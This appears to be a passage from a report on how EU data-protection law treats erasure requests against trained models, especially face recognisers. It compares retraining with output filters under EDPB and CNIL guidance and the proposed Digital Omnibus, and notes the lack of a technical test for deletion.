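The opinion also lists output filters and techniques that "remove or suppress personal data" after training as safeguards for organisations that justify their use of data by a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against people's rights. The EDPB distinguishes such safeguards from measures the law already requires, so including filters among them does not make filtering a form of erasure. If an organisation trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase the data or even the model. When deciding whether such an order is proportionate, the regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

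France's regulator, CNIL, gives more practical advice in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). If a model is not anonymous, people can exercise their rights over both the model and its training data. CNIL considers retraining and filters practical responses, but describes the available solutions as either very expensive and delicate, or imperfect. The appropriate response depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm disclosure could do and how much the remedy would cost the organisation.

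When retraining would be disproportionate, the organisation must use robust filters or other measures on the outputs, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data over blacklists of people who have exercised their rights. A filter that suppresses one person's class is in effect a blacklist, but a face recogniser cannot easily follow a general rule instead, because its purpose is to name people.

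Proportionality will often favour retraining for the small classifiers in this literature. Yong and colleagues retrained ten CIFAR-10 networks in under an hour, so an operator of a similar network could hardly argue that retraining takes too long. An operator whose network takes days to retrain, like Kim and colleagues' ImageNet model, would have a stronger case for using a filter.

The European Commission has proposed a rule on when suppressing data in a model can replace removing it. The rule is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, and covers special categories of personal data, such as health data. Under the proposed Article 9(5), which the Council of European Dentists (2026) reproduces, an organisation that finds such data in a model would have to remove it. If that took disproportionate effort, the organisation would instead have to keep the data from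 producing outputs or reaching third parties. The Commission's explanation, quoted by Out-Law, gives re-engineering the model as an example of disproportionate effort.

The exception would probably not help the operator of a face recogniser. Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) explain that it effectively covers only data that remain despite measures to keep them out, whereas a face recogniser uses biometric data on purpose. The rule was still a proposal in June 2026, when CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) recommended framing it as an obligation throughout a model's life.

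These texts do not specify a technical test for whether a class is gone from a model's weights. The EDPB lists membership inference and model inversion among the attacks to test against, but does not mention linear probes. A probe would be a difficult legal standard, because in Cai and colleagues' face-recognition test, a probe still recognised the removed person after retraining. If that result proved that personal data remained, retraining would not have satisfied a deletion request either.
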